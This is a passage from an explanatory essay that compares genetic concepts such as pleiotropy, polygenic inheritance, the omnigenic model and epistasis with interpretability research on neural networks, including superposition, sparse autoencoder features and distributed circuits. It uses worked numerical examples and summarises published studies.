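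Both sides could therefore accept that a gene has one *notable* effect, provided they specify how large an effect must be to count and in which environment. Otherwise, "this gene affects only one trait" may mean only that the study was too small to detect other effects.

### Three topics in two neurons

A network can give one neuron several jobs for a reason that has little to do with shared chemistry. Suppose it has to keep track of three topics, chess, volcanoes and tax law, with only two neurons. Picture the two activations as a point on a sheet of paper, with one neuron measured across the page and the other up it. (To keep the arithmetic simple, these activations can be negative.) The network assigns each topic a direction: chess at 90 degrees, which is straight up, volcanoes at 210 and tax law at 330. As coordinates, with the horizontal neuron first, these are

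chess = (0, 1), volcanoes = (−0.87, −0.5), tax law = (0.87, −0.5)

A later part of the network reads each topic from the activations, using these coordinates as weights. For a text about chess alone, the chess reading is 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, and the volcano and tax readings are both −0.5. If the later part turns negative numbers into zero, the readings are correctly 1 for chess and 0 for the other topics. The same method works for a text about volcanoes alone or tax law alone.

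The arrangement fails when topics appear together. A text about both chess and volcanoes gives a reading of only 0.5 for each, and if all three topics appear at equal strength, they cancel out and every reading is zero. This does little harm if the topics are rare. If each one independently appears in one text in a hundred, about 297 texts in 10,000 contain at least one topic, but only about 3 contain two or more. This arrangement, called superposition, lets the network track a third topic, with errors in about 1% of the texts where any of the topics comes up.

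Suppose a researcher removes one neuron by setting its activation to zero. The table gives the reading for each topic when a text contains only that topic.

| Topic in the text | Intact network | Vertical neuron removed | Horizontal neuron removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Volcanoes | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Tax law | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Without the vertical neuron, the network can no longer detect chess, but it still detects volcanoes and tax law fairly well. The neuron had an activation of −0.5 whenever either of those two topics appeared, and it supplied a quarter of the reading for each. A researcher who counts any reading above 0.5 as a success would see no loss for those two topics, and would wrongly report that the neuron encodes only chess.

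The neuron looks specialised only because the chess direction lines up with it. Turning all three directions clockwise by 30 degrees doesn't change how well the intact network works, because the readings depend only on the angles between the directions. But the volcano direction now lies along the horizontal neuron, so removing that neuron erases the volcano reading and leaves the chess reading at 0.75. Someone running the same experiment on this network would find a "volcano neuron" instead of a "chess neuron".

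Superposition therefore differs from most pleiotropy. The symptoms of sickle-cell disease all result from one altered protein, and a biologist who understands the protein can explain each of them. Chess and tax law have no such connection, and the only explanation for their sharing a neuron is that they rarely appear in the same text. Pleiotropic effects also tend to occur together in the same patient, whereas superposition works best when the features that share a neuron almost never occur together. Genes come closest to superposition when, like the HOX genes, they do one thing in the early embryo and another later. Even then, the cell reuses the same protein, which usually does similar chemical work each time.

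### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write short explanations of what activates each of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an older language model. Only 5,203 of the explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in the neuron's activity. Superposition is a popular explanation for results like this, but a neuron can seem to have several functions even in a network with enough neurons to represent each feature separately.

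Two neurons can represent two topics, with chess as the direction at 45 degrees and volcanoes as the direction at 135. These directions are perpendicular, so the topics never interfere, even when they appear together, and a researcher who rotates the axes by 45 degrees finds one axis for each topic. The vertical neuron still looks polysemantic, because either topic gives it an activation of about 0.71. With three topics in two neurons, no rotation could give each topic its own axis.

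The calculation itself may also call for a mixture. To multiply x by y, a network can use the identity

xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)²

and give one group of neurons the job of tracking x + y. Such a neuron is active when x is large and when y is large. It seems to have two meanings if one expects a neuron for each input, but it has one if one thinks of the sum.

A neuron may represent a single concept that the observer doesn't know. For example, a neuron might track entropy, a physical measure of disorder that rises when a gas gets warmer and also when two gases mix. Someone who had never studied thermodynamics might well describe the neuron as tracking "heat, and also mixing" and call it polysemantic. In cases like these, the reply that the researcher chose the wrong unit or description is correct.

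### From neurons to directions to features

If neurons are the wrong unit, directions are the natural next candidate. The chess direction in the example has a clear meaning however it lies relative to the neurons. But replacing neurons with directions does not separate the effects. To remove a direction u of length 1 from the activations h, a researcher subtracts the part of h that lies along it, which leaves h − (u·h)u, where u·h is the reading of u. If the text contains only a different feature, with direction v, the reading of v drops from 1 to

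1 − (u·v)²

For any two of the three topics, u·v is −0.5, so removing the chess direction cuts the other readings to 0.75, just as removing the neuron did. The damage is much smaller in a large network, which has thousands of dimensions and room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions. If u·v is 0.1, the loss is 1%. But when there are more features than dimensions, the loss cannot be zero for every feature.

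A better method is to subtract the chess feature only when chess is present. On a text about volcanoes, the chess reading is −0.5. If negative readings count as "absent", nothing is subtracted and the volcano reading stays at 1. The unit is now a direction plus a rule for when it is active, and removing it affects only chess. In this small example, the claim that one part encodes one thing holds fully when the unit is defined this way.

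Sparse autoencoders are meant to find such units in real models. The autoencoder takes the activations h, works out a strength z for every feature in a large dictionary, and rebuilds the activations by adding up the features' directions d in proportion to their strengths:

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where b is a constant. Training adjusts the dictionary so that ĥ comes close to h while nearly all of the strengths are zero. Some versions penalise the sum of the strengths, and others keep the k largest and discard the rest. Nobody tells the autoencoder what the features should be about. Researchers, or another language model, label each feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it.

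The labels are often impressively specific, but we would want different autoencoders to find the same features before concluding that those are *the* parts of the model.

### Whether autoencoders agree

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that a canonical set of units should be unique, complete, and made up of units that do not break down into smaller ones. They tested the last two requirements on autoencoders of different sizes, mostly trained on GPT-2.

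To test whether smaller dictionaries were complete, they added features from larger ones. In a dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close match in a dictionary of 768, including one that was active on the phrase "make sure". Adding unmatched features generally helped the smaller autoencoder rebuild the activations, so it had been missing information rather than just describing the same information more coarsely.

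Researchers tested whether features can be broken down into other features by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. A feature for Albert Einstein split into features for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The second autoencoder captured only 55% of the variation among the directions, so this list may leave out much of what the Einstein feature contains. Still, when GPT-4o-mini had to match lists like this to the right original feature out of five, it succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

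Leask and colleagues attribute features that represent combinations to the pressure to use few features at a time. For example, if a network represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with six features can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square", while a dictionary with nine can have a feature for each combination and activate only "blue square". Training that rewards descriptions with fewer active features will favour the nine combinations, even if the network itself handles colour and shape separately.

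*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that sparse autoencoders do not find a unique set of features. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random initial weights, and matched the features between the two runs as well as they could. For a small model, Pythia 160M, 42% of the features had a counterpart in the other run. For Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, only 30% did. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in no other. Some of these had sensible labels, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

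These percentages depend on what counts as a counterpart. Paulo and Belrose required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means two directions are identical and 0 means they are perpendicular. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random directions would almost never reach 0.7. But 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so two features counted as shared can still differ noticeably.

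In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The average feature reappeared in roughly three runs out of four. Features reappeared much more often than in Paulo and Belrose's study, but the model, layer and dictionary size were different, and the matching rule was looser because it compared only the directions that rebuild the activations.

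Deleting some of the stable features also damaged the model's predictions more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to spelling and punctuation, while the stable ones responded more often to phrases and meanings.

Together, even the unstable features covered much the same region of the space of activations in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues think that different runs often end up with different axes for the same region. Similarly, two people can describe the same positions on a map, one by distances north and east and the other by distances north-east and north-west, without having any axis in common. In an artificial test, Gerasimov and colleagues placed 20 features in a shared plane and spread 80 others through the full space. The autoencoders found the 80 almost every time, but they found a typical feature in the plane in only about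 a quarter of the runs. This shows that the mechanism can produce unstable features, though not that it produces all of those in GPT-2.

In one control experiment, they trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic labelling could still give the features high scores, but few of the features reappeared in other runs. A convincing label is therefore poor evidence that a feature is a real part of the model, and reappearing across runs is better evidence.

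*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes the strongest case for a unique set of features. It assumes that a model builds each activation by adding a few features from a large dictionary, and proves that under certain conditions this dictionary is the only efficient one. Any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must use at least twice as many features for some inputs. The paper also proves that an autoencoder with too small a dictionary should still find the most common of the true features, and that larger ones should keep these and add rarer ones.

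They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers for purposes such as search. About 70% of the feature directions in dictionaries with 4,096 entries had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the overlap was mostly close to zero. Larger dictionaries also separated some mixed features. A small one had a single feature for mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, while the largest had separate features for them.

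The theorem's conditions exclude the example of the blue square, so the two do not contradict each other. Peng and colleagues assume that all combinations of features occur and that their strengths vary independently. If a figure can be strongly blue and only slightly square, or the reverse, then a single "blue square" direction cannot describe both cases, and separate features for colour and shape work better. If colour and shape are all or nothing, the combined feature works perfectly. Whether a model has a unique set of features therefore depends partly on whether its features come in degrees, which has to be checked for each model.

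Current evidence suggests that many autoencoder features are stable enough to be plausible candidates for parts of a model, but many others are not. Even in the embedding models that Peng and colleagues tested, which don't write text, about 30% of the directions failed to persist. It is also unclear whether a dictionary is always the best place to look, since Arora and colleagues found that neurons gave an equally sparse description in one type of layer. Hu and colleagues recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. A researcher who finds a selective neuron should check whether the rest of the population carries the same information without it, as it does in the brain's prefrontal cortex, and one who finds a pattern across many neurons should check whether a few of them would be enough.

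### What counts as one trait

Testing whether one part encodes one trait requires a way to count traits as well as parts. Geneticists have long struggled with how to count traits. A mutation in the gene *SLC45A2*, for example, can change the colour of both the skin and the eyes. This counts as two effects if traits are divided by organ, but as one if pigmentation is a single trait. The UK Biobank estimates of pleiotropy, 5.4% and more than half of the genome, differ largely because of such choices about how to count traits.

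Orgogozo and colleagues discuss two ways to decide what counts as one trait. The biologists Richard Lewontin and Günter Wagner defined a character, or trait, as a part of the organism that can evolve more or less independently of the rest. Orgogozo and colleagues prefer to start from the mutation and treat everything it changes as one difference, however many organs are involved. This suits their aim of tracing how organisms came to differ, but it cannot support the claim that genes encode single traits, because it would make the claim true by definition. The anaemia, pain, strokes, infections and resistance to malaria caused by the sickle-cell mutation would all count as one effect.

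Dividing a trait well can still reveal real genetic structure. In one group of fruit flies, the overall darkness of the abdomen has complicated genetics, but when researchers scored parts of the abdomen separately, they found distinct genetic control of each. The match between parts and genes was a discovery because the researchers had chosen the parts before they knew which genes would match them.

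The same problem comes up in neural networks. Praising bad poems and agreeing with wrong sums could count as two traits, or as one trait, flattering the user. A feature that affected both would look polysemantic if they counted as two traits and specific if they counted as one. Larger autoencoders do not remove this choice. In their largest dictionary for one model, Peng and colleagues found 114,762 pairs of a general feature and a more specific one, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. A text about hash browns can activate all three. If a researcher deletes the general food feature and the model can still recognise hash browns, the model has lost one trait on a list that includes "food", but only part of a trait on a list that includes "everything to do with food".

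## One trait from many parts: polygenic traits and distributed mechanisms

Thousands of genes affect height, so even a gene that affected only height would not be *the* gene for height. Geneticists call a trait polygenic if many genes influence it, usually by a small amount each. Height is the standard example because it is easy to measure and runs strongly in families. According to *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face*, a 2025 review, twin studies put its heritability (the share of variation between people due to genetic differences) at around 80%.

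### How small effects add up

In the early 1900s, Mendel's followers worked mostly on traits that come in distinct types, like round and wrinkled peas. Their opponents, the biometricians, measured traits that vary smoothly, such as height, and believed that Mendel's genetics could not explain them. Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017), in *An expanded view of complex traits*, recount how the statistician Ronald Fisher largely settled the dispute in 1918 by showing that many genes, each inherited in Mendel's way, together produce a smooth bell curve. In its simplest form, the model is

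height = c + a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + aₙgₙ + e

where g is the number of copies of the taller allele a person has at a given site (0, 1 or 2), a is the height each copy adds, c is a constant, and e covers everything else, including diet and chance.

Suppose 100 sites in the genome affect height, the allele that increases height has a frequency of one half at each site, and each copy adds 1 cm. A person's 200 alleles are like 200 coin tosses, with 100 tall alleles on average and a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. About two thirds of people will be within 7 cm of the average height, which is roughly the spread among adult men. Now suppose 10,000 sites affect height and each copy adds only 1 mm. The standard deviation is about 71 alleles, which is again about 7 cm. Someone 14 cm taller than average has about 10,140 tall alleles out of 20,000, compared with the average of 10,000.

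Each site contributes 2p(1 − p)a² to the variance (the square of the standard deviation), where p is the frequency of the allele that increases height. Each site accounts for 1% of the genetic variance if 100 sites contribute equally, and 0.01% if 10,000 do.

*A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022) combined data from 5.4 million people and found 12,111 variants independently associated with height. These lie in 7,209 segments that make up about 21% of the genome. A score that adds up their effects accounts for around 40% of the variation in height among people of European ancestry. The average of the parents' heights predicts height about as well, and combining it with the score raises the figure to 54%. Unlike the parents' average, the score can also predict height differences between siblings.

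Among people of mainly African ancestry, the same score accounts for only about 10% of the variation. Yengo and colleagues attribute most of this loss of accuracy to differences between populations in how common the variants are and which ones people inherit together. Many of the 12,111 variants are probably markers for nearby variants that affect height, and a marker may not work as well in another population.

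The densest cluster on the map, with 25 associations, is near *ACAN*, a gene in which damaging mutations cause short stature and skeletal disorders. The height segments also contributed no more than their share to the heritability of body-mass index, so they are not just regions that affect every trait. Boyle and colleagues had earlier estimated that more than 100,000 variants affect height, and that most stretches of 100,000 DNA letters contain at least one. Yengo and colleagues' results don't fit those estimates very well, because nearly all of the effect of common variants came from a fifth of the genome, though that is still a large part of it.

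### Core and peripheral genes

Many genes can affect one trait because a gene doesn't have to be specific to the relevant tissue to contribute. Boyle and colleagues noticed that genes active only in irrelevant tissues contribute little or nothing to the heritability of a disease. Genes active in the brain contribute to the heritability of schizophrenia, but most of them are also active in many other tissues. Together, these broadly active genes contribute more than the brain-specific ones, simply because there are more of them.

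Boyle and colleagues explain this with their omnigenic model, in which a modest number of core genes affect the trait directly. Nearly all the other genes active in the same cells are peripheral, and affect the trait only by changing what the core genes do. Regulatory networks are so interconnected that almost any active gene is likely to be within a few steps of a core gene. Since peripheral genes may outnumber core genes by 100 to 1 or more, their tiny effects can add up to most of the heritability.

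Liu, Li and Pritchard (2019), in *Trans Effects on Gene Expression Can Drive Omnigenic Inheritance*, made this precise. A core gene is one whose product affects the trait without going through the regulation of another gene. If x₁ to x_M are the expression levels of the M core genes, then the trait Y is

Y = Ȳ + γ₁(x₁ − x̄₁) + … + γ_M(x_M − x̄_M) + ε

where bars mark averages, each γ is the direct effect of one core gene, and ε is everything else. Peripheral genes do not appear in the equation. Once we know the state of the core genes, knowing the peripheral ones adds nothing.

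The variance of Y includes a term for each core gene and a term for each pair of them. Suppose there are 100 core genes, each with a variance of 1 and an effect of 1, and the correlation between any two is only 0.05. The single genes contribute 100 to the variance, and the 4,950 pairs contribute 4,950 × 2 × 0.05 = 495, or more than 80% of the total. Unless two core genes are neighbours in the genome, any genetic cause of their correlation must be a variant elsewhere that affects both. A peripheral gene can therefore matter a good deal if its effects on many core genes shift Y in the same direction rather than mostly cancelling out.

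Several findings support the model's account of peripheral genes. Liu and colleagues estimate that about 70% of the heritability of a typical gene's expression comes from distant variants. In mice, *Transcripts with high distal heritability mediate genetic effects on complex metabolic traits* (2025) found that distant regulation accounted for most of the differences in expression related to metabolic traits. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways* (2021) reports that even a trait much simpler than a complicated disease, the level of urate (a waste product) in the blood, can be hugely polygenic.

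The model's claim about core genes is more doubtful. In *Common Disease Is More Complex Than Implied by the Core Gene Omnigenic Model*, Wray, Wijmenga and colleagues (2018) doubt that common diseases have so few core genes. They argue that if there are many, the model may be impossible to tell apart from a model with no core genes. They also object that "omnigenic" describes the same genetic architecture as Fisher's model with a very large number of genes. Liu and colleagues reply that Fisher's model does not specify how many variants to expect in practice, or how they act.

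Researchers often look for core genes by finding rare mutations with large effects. *The Polygenic and Monogenic Basis of Blood Traits and Diseases* (2020) treated the genes behind inherited blood disorders as the core genes for blood-cell traits, and found a pattern consistent with the omnigenic model. But Wray and colleagues point out that a rare, severe mutation often causes a different or more serious illness than the common disease, so the mutated gene may not be central to the common disease.

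Even the researchers who coined the term "core gene" have changed which genes they apply it to. In 2017, Boyle and colleagues gave *IRX3* and *IRX5*, which influence how fat cells develop, as examples of core genes for obesity. Two years later, Liu and colleagues listed the same genes as likely "peripheral master regulators", which act by controlling several core genes at once. The stricter definition explains the change, but it also requires researchers to know most of the regulatory network before they can call a gene core. Some later work has narrowed the model's other sweeping claim, that a variant active in a tissue affects every trait that depends on that tissue. *The interaction of biological network topology and mutation effects in complex trait evolution* (2026) argues that regulatory networks are modular, which confines most side effects to particular pathways.

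### Which genes come first

*Specificity, length and luck drive gene rankings in association studies* (Spence, Mostafavi and colleagues, 2025) compares two standard ways to rank the genes that affect a trait, which may number in the thousands. In a genome-wide association study, researchers test common variants one at a time, and most of the variants they link to a trait lie outside protein-coding DNA. In a burden test, they pool the rare variants that disable one gene and compare people who carry any of them with people who carry none.

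Across 209 traits in the UK Biobank, only 26% of the genes that burden tests identified were in the top regions from association studies. For height, the gene *NPR2* ranked second in the burden test, but its region ranked 243rd in the association study. The region around *HHIP* ranked third in the association study but had essentially no signal in the burden test. Neither result looks like a mistake, since mutations in *NPR2* can cause short stature and *HHIP* has a role in bone formation.

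Spence and colleagues distinguish two things that "a height gene" could mean. Imagine a gene that is active only in growing bones, so that disabling it makes people shorter and does little else. Another gene is active throughout the body, and disabling it makes people shorter still but also damages several organs. The widely active gene is more important for height, and the bone gene is more specific to it:

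importance = γ₁²

specificity = γ₁² / (γ₁² + γ₂² + γ₃² + …)

Here γ₁ is the effect on height of disabling the gene, and the other γs are the effects on all the other traits that matter for survival and reproduction, in comparable units. If the bone gene has a squared effect of 1 on height and squared effects that total 1.25 across all the traits, including height, its specificity is 1/1.25 = 0.8. If the widely active gene has a squared effect of 4 on height and a total of 40, its specificity is 4/40 = 0.1.

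A burden test will tend to rank the bone gene first, even though it has half the effect on height. The strength of the signal depends on both how many people carry a disabled copy and how much shorter they are. Natural selection removes disabled copies faster the more harm they do overall, so very few people carry a disabled copy of the widely active gene. Together, these factors make the expected signal proportional to specificity. It is also proportional to the length of the gene's coding sequence, because a longer gene can break in more places, regardless of its effect on height.

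Association studies favour variants that mainly affect the trait being studied, though the genes those variants act on may affect many traits. For example, a variant that changes a widely active gene's expression only in growing bone could affect height and little else. Luck also matters, because a variant that has become common by chance is easier to detect than a rare one with an equally large effect.

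The 2020 article *Genes and genomes and unnecessary complexity in precision medicine* concludes that because traits share genes, no genes are specific for a trait. This is too strong if specificity comes in degrees. The bone gene would then deserve the name "height gene" more than most, although thousands of others also influence height.

### Distributed mechanisms in networks

A mechanism in a neural network is distributed to the extent that many parts together produce a behaviour and no single part accounts for much of it. The parts may each add a little to the same total, as the alleles for height do, so losing one rarely changes the result much. They may also each do a different step in a sequence, in which case losing one can prevent the behaviour. Real circuits often combine the two arrangements, with several parts sharing each step.

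Early studies of image classifiers had already given reason to doubt that the most recognisable neurons contribute most to a network's accuracy. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018), Ari Morcos and colleagues at DeepMind measured a neuron's selectivity as (μ₁ − μ₂)/(μ₁ + μ₂), where μ₁ is its average response to the class of image that activates it most and μ₂ is its average response to all the others. Selectivity is 1 for a neuron that responds only to cats, say, and 0 for one that responds equally to every class. They then removed neurons and found that selectivity was a poor guide to how much the network's accuracy fell. Bolei Zhou and colleagues replied the same year that removing a single unit could badly damage recognition of a few classes while barely changing overall accuracy, so a selective neuron could still be important for recognising cats.

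The best-known early circuit in a language model works in stages. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They traced this to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the parts that move information from one position in the text to another. Some heads detect that John's name occurs twice, others pass this on, and a final group copies the other name. Other sets of parts can sometimes account for the same behaviour. Researchers can now search automatically among units far smaller than attention heads.

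Arora and colleagues did this with individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with about 460,000 neurons of the kind they studied. One of their tasks was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "have" over "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They measured m, the model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one. To test a set of neurons C, they set all the other neurons to their average activations and calculated how much of m survived:

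faithfulness = [m(C) − m(none)] / [m(all) − m(none)]

where "none" means that every neuron is at its average. They also did the reverse, fixing the neurons in C at their averages and leaving the others alone. An ideal circuit would score 1 on the first test and 0 on the reverse. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores on both. The attention heads kept working throughout, so these neurons are sufficient only with the rest of the machinery in place. And since the replacement was an average rather than zero, a neuron that merely supplies a constant would not count as part of the circuit.

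The number of parts depends heavily on what one counts as a part. Arora and colleagues needed circuits roughly 100 times larger when they used the numbers each layer outputs instead of the activations of the neurons inside it. The model and its behaviour were the same, so whether a mechanism is distributed or concentrated depends on the choice of units.

They also traced how the model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, which takes two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. An automatic search found 257 neurons with a substantial influence on the answer. The researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". They then multiplied the activations in each group by a chosen factor. Suppressing the two "Texas" neurons made the model name capitals of other states. Changing the activations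 altered the model's top answer for every group except "state".

Changing the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group could make the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of 50 questions about capitals. A circuit of many parts can therefore still contain one part that a particular step largely depends on.

### Candidate genes and candidate neurons

For years, geneticists could not afford to search the whole genome, so they tested genes they already suspected. They suspected *SLC6A4* in depression because many antidepressants act on the protein it encodes, which removes the signalling chemical serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues studied 847 New Zealanders and reported that people with a short version of a stretch of DNA near the gene were more likely to become depressed after stressful events. Hundreds of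 papers on the gene followed.

In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested 18 genes that had each appeared in at least ten studies of depression, using samples of roughly 62,000 to 443,000 people. They found no clear evidence that the variants earlier studies had focused on affected depression, alone or in combination with stressful experiences. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

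The earlier studies were far too small. Geneticists at the time expected a handful of genes with moderate effects. Boyle and colleagues recall a 1999 analysis of autism that inferred at least 15 genetic sites, which seemed strikingly high then. To have an 80% chance of detecting a variant that accounts for 0.01% of the variation in a trait, a study needs about 78,000 people at the usual threshold, which a variant with no effect passes 5% of the time.

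Small studies can still produce many positive results. A researcher who tries 20 independent combinations of variant, symptom and subgroup has a 64% chance that at least one will pass the 5% significance threshold by luck. Or suppose that 10 out of 1,000 candidate variants affect depression and each study has a 20% chance of detecting a real effect. Testing all 1,000 will give about 2 true discoveries and 50 false ones. If journals mainly publish positive results, the published evidence will look strong. Genome-wide studies deal with this by testing variants across the whole genome and requiring much stronger evidence, usually a p-value below 5 in 100 million.

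Interpretability researchers can fall into similar habits. They may study a neuron because it looks meaningful, try it on a few prompts built from one template, and publish the examples that worked. Arora and colleagues avoided the worst of this by scoring all the neurons of the kind they were studying and testing their agreement circuits on 40 sentence pairs per task that they had not used to find the circuits. But the sentences followed four simple templates, and the Texas circuit includes only the 23 neurons whose descriptions made sense, leaving out 234 others that also had a substantial influence on the answer. This makes the mechanism look tidier than it is, much as listing only the brain-related genes would for schizophrenia.

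Claims about neural networks are much easier to test than claims about human genetics. Anyone with a copy of the weights can repeat an experiment in an afternoon, remove any neuron, and try thousands of new prompts, while Border and colleagues needed data from hundreds of thousands of volunteers. Repeating the same prompts on the same weights should give the same answer every time, so it only checks for mistakes. The counterpart of a new sample of people is a new set of prompts, preferably written by someone else. A claim about language models in general also needs to be tested on models from other training runs.

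### A part that contributes one per cent

In the earlier example of 100 sites where each copy of the taller allele adds 1 cm, people with two copies at one site are on average 2 cm taller than people with none there. Knowing someone's alleles at that site would reduce the standard deviation of the error in a guess at their height from 7.07 cm to 7.04 cm. The allele makes a difference to height, so in Dawkins's sense it is a gene for being taller. If "encodes" means more than that, a single one of the 100 sites probably does not encode height.

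But a gene that accounts for little of the natural variation can still be important, as with the histone genes. Wray and colleagues note that a drug can work well even if common variants in the gene it targets have only small effects. In *Challenges in understanding common disease*, a 2017 interview, a quantitative geneticist gives the example of statins, which are very effective even though they act on highly polygenic traits, blood lipids and heart disease.

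When the outcome is a choice, one small contribution may make no visible difference. Suppose 100 neurons each add 0.04 to a model's score for "are" over "is", for a total of 4. If those are the only two options, the model gives "are" a probability of 98.2%. Removing any one of the neurons lowers this to 98.1%, so the model still prefers "are". Removing all 100 lowers it to 50%, which leaves the model with no preference between the two verbs.

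So perhaps the set as a whole encodes the trait. This claim is informative only if the set is small, because the set of all neurons has a faithfulness of 1 for every behaviour. What else the set does also matters. Arora and colleagues' agreement tests show that a few hundred neurons are enough for the model to get the verb right, but they don't show that those neurons do nothing else.

Different people can also have the same height or disease because of different alleles. Wray and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary disease that depends on 100 sites. The average person has 20 risk alleles, and patients usually have more, but nearly every patient has a different combination. The full list of sites describes the population, but no particular subset of risk alleles is common to all patients.

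A person's genetic score for height is a sum that geneticists calculate, and no molecule in the body stores it. In a transformer, by contrast, the sum of many small contributions for "are" over "is" exists inside the model, in the running total that the layers share. There is therefore a stronger case for saying that a set of agreement neurons together encodes something than for saying that the 12,111 variants for height do. In the omnigenic model, the closest equivalent to this total would be the expression levels of the core genes, if there are few enough of them to identify.

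## Interaction and compensation between parts

In the simple model of height, each site in the genome has a definite share of the variation because the effects add up. One more tall allele adds the same 1 cm whatever other alleles the person carries. Many parts are not independent in this way. When the effect of one part depends on another, there may be no fixed amount that each contributes.

### Bricks and mortar

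In a 1974 article, reprinted as *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006), Richard Lewontin compared the effects of genes and environment to the work of two men building a wall. If both men lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each one laid. But if one man lays all the bricks and his partner only prepares the mortar, comparing the volumes of the two materials would be an absurd way to share out the credit. Lewontin thought it just as absurd to divide a man's height into inches from his genes and inches from his environment.

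Geneticists usually ask how much of the *variation* in height is due to genes and how much to environment, since it would be absurd to divide an individual's height between the two. Lewontin objected that the answer describes only one population at one time. Suppose a plant grows to 20 cm if it has a certain allele and also gets fertiliser, and to 10 cm otherwise. In a field where half the plants have the allele and 90% get fertiliser, the allele accounts for 82% of the variance, fertiliser for 9%, and their interaction for the other 9%. In a second field, where plants respond to fertiliser in the same way but 90% have the allele and half get fertiliser, the allele accounts for 9% and fertiliser for 82%.

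The shares don't predict what happens when one source of variation disappears. If half the plants have the allele and an independently chosen half get fertiliser, the variance in height is 18.75 square centimetres. Giving every plant fertiliser removes the environmental variation but raises the variance in height to 25, because the allele now makes a difference to all the plants instead of half of them.

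Lewontin allows one exception, when effects simply add together. If the allele adds 5 cm in any soil and fertiliser adds 5 cm to any plant, we can state each effect without describing the field (although its share of the variance still depends on how common it is). He warns against assuming that real organisms are like this. In data on fruit-fly larvae at three temperatures, most genotypes survived better at some temperatures than at others, and one genotype could do better than another at one temperature but worse at a different one. Lewontin wanted geneticists to study the norm of reaction, a table of the trait that each genotype produces in each environment.

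*Interactionism, Post-interactionism, and Causal Complexity* (Ferreira Ruiz and Umerez, 2021) argues that causes can be distinguished and compared even though they interact. Nobody can say what percentage of a brick wall is due to the mortar, but a builder can explain what mortar does and why bricks cannot do it. Lewontin's argument can therefore rule out claims about a part's share of an effect without ruling out claims about what the part does.

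### Either part, or both

In the simplest cases, a system has two parts, A and B, and a trait that is either present or absent. Either part alone may be enough to produce the trait, or both may be needed.

| | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing A | 0% | 100% |
| Loss from removing B | 0% | 100% |
| Sum of those two losses | 0% | 200% |
| Loss from removing both | 100% | 100% |
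| Shapley value of each part | 50% | 50% |

If we take the loss from removing a part as its share of the trait, the shares in the first system add up to nothing, and those in the second add up to 200%. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a coalition, always gives shares with the right total. It starts with no parts, adds them one at a time, and averages what each part contributes over all the possible orders. Write v(A) for the strength of the trait when only A is present, v(AB) when both are, and v(0) when neither is. With two parts there are two orders, so A's value is

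½ [v(A) − v(0)] + ½ [v(AB) − v(B)]

When either part is enough, A contributes everything if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its average contribution is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. When both are needed, A contributes nothing if it comes first and everything if it comes second, which also averages to ½. The Shapley value is therefore the same for two systems with opposite organisations. Any other method that treats interchangeable parts alike and makes the shares add up to 100% also gives each part half, because A and B are interchangeable in both systems.

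A measure of interaction does separate the two systems:

interaction = loss from removing both − loss from removing A − loss from removing B

This is 100% when either part is enough, −100% when both are needed, and zero when the effects simply add up.

The effect of one gene can depend on which versions of other genes are present, an interaction geneticists call epistasis. William Bateson crossed two white-flowered varieties of sweet pea and got purple flowers. Making the pigment takes two working genes, and each variety had a defect in a different one. In Labradors, the gene *TYRP1* makes the difference between a black coat and a brown one, but only in dogs with a working copy of the gene *MC1R*. Dogs without one are yellow whichever version of *TYRP1* they have. Orgogozo and colleagues describe cases like these as differences embedded in differences.

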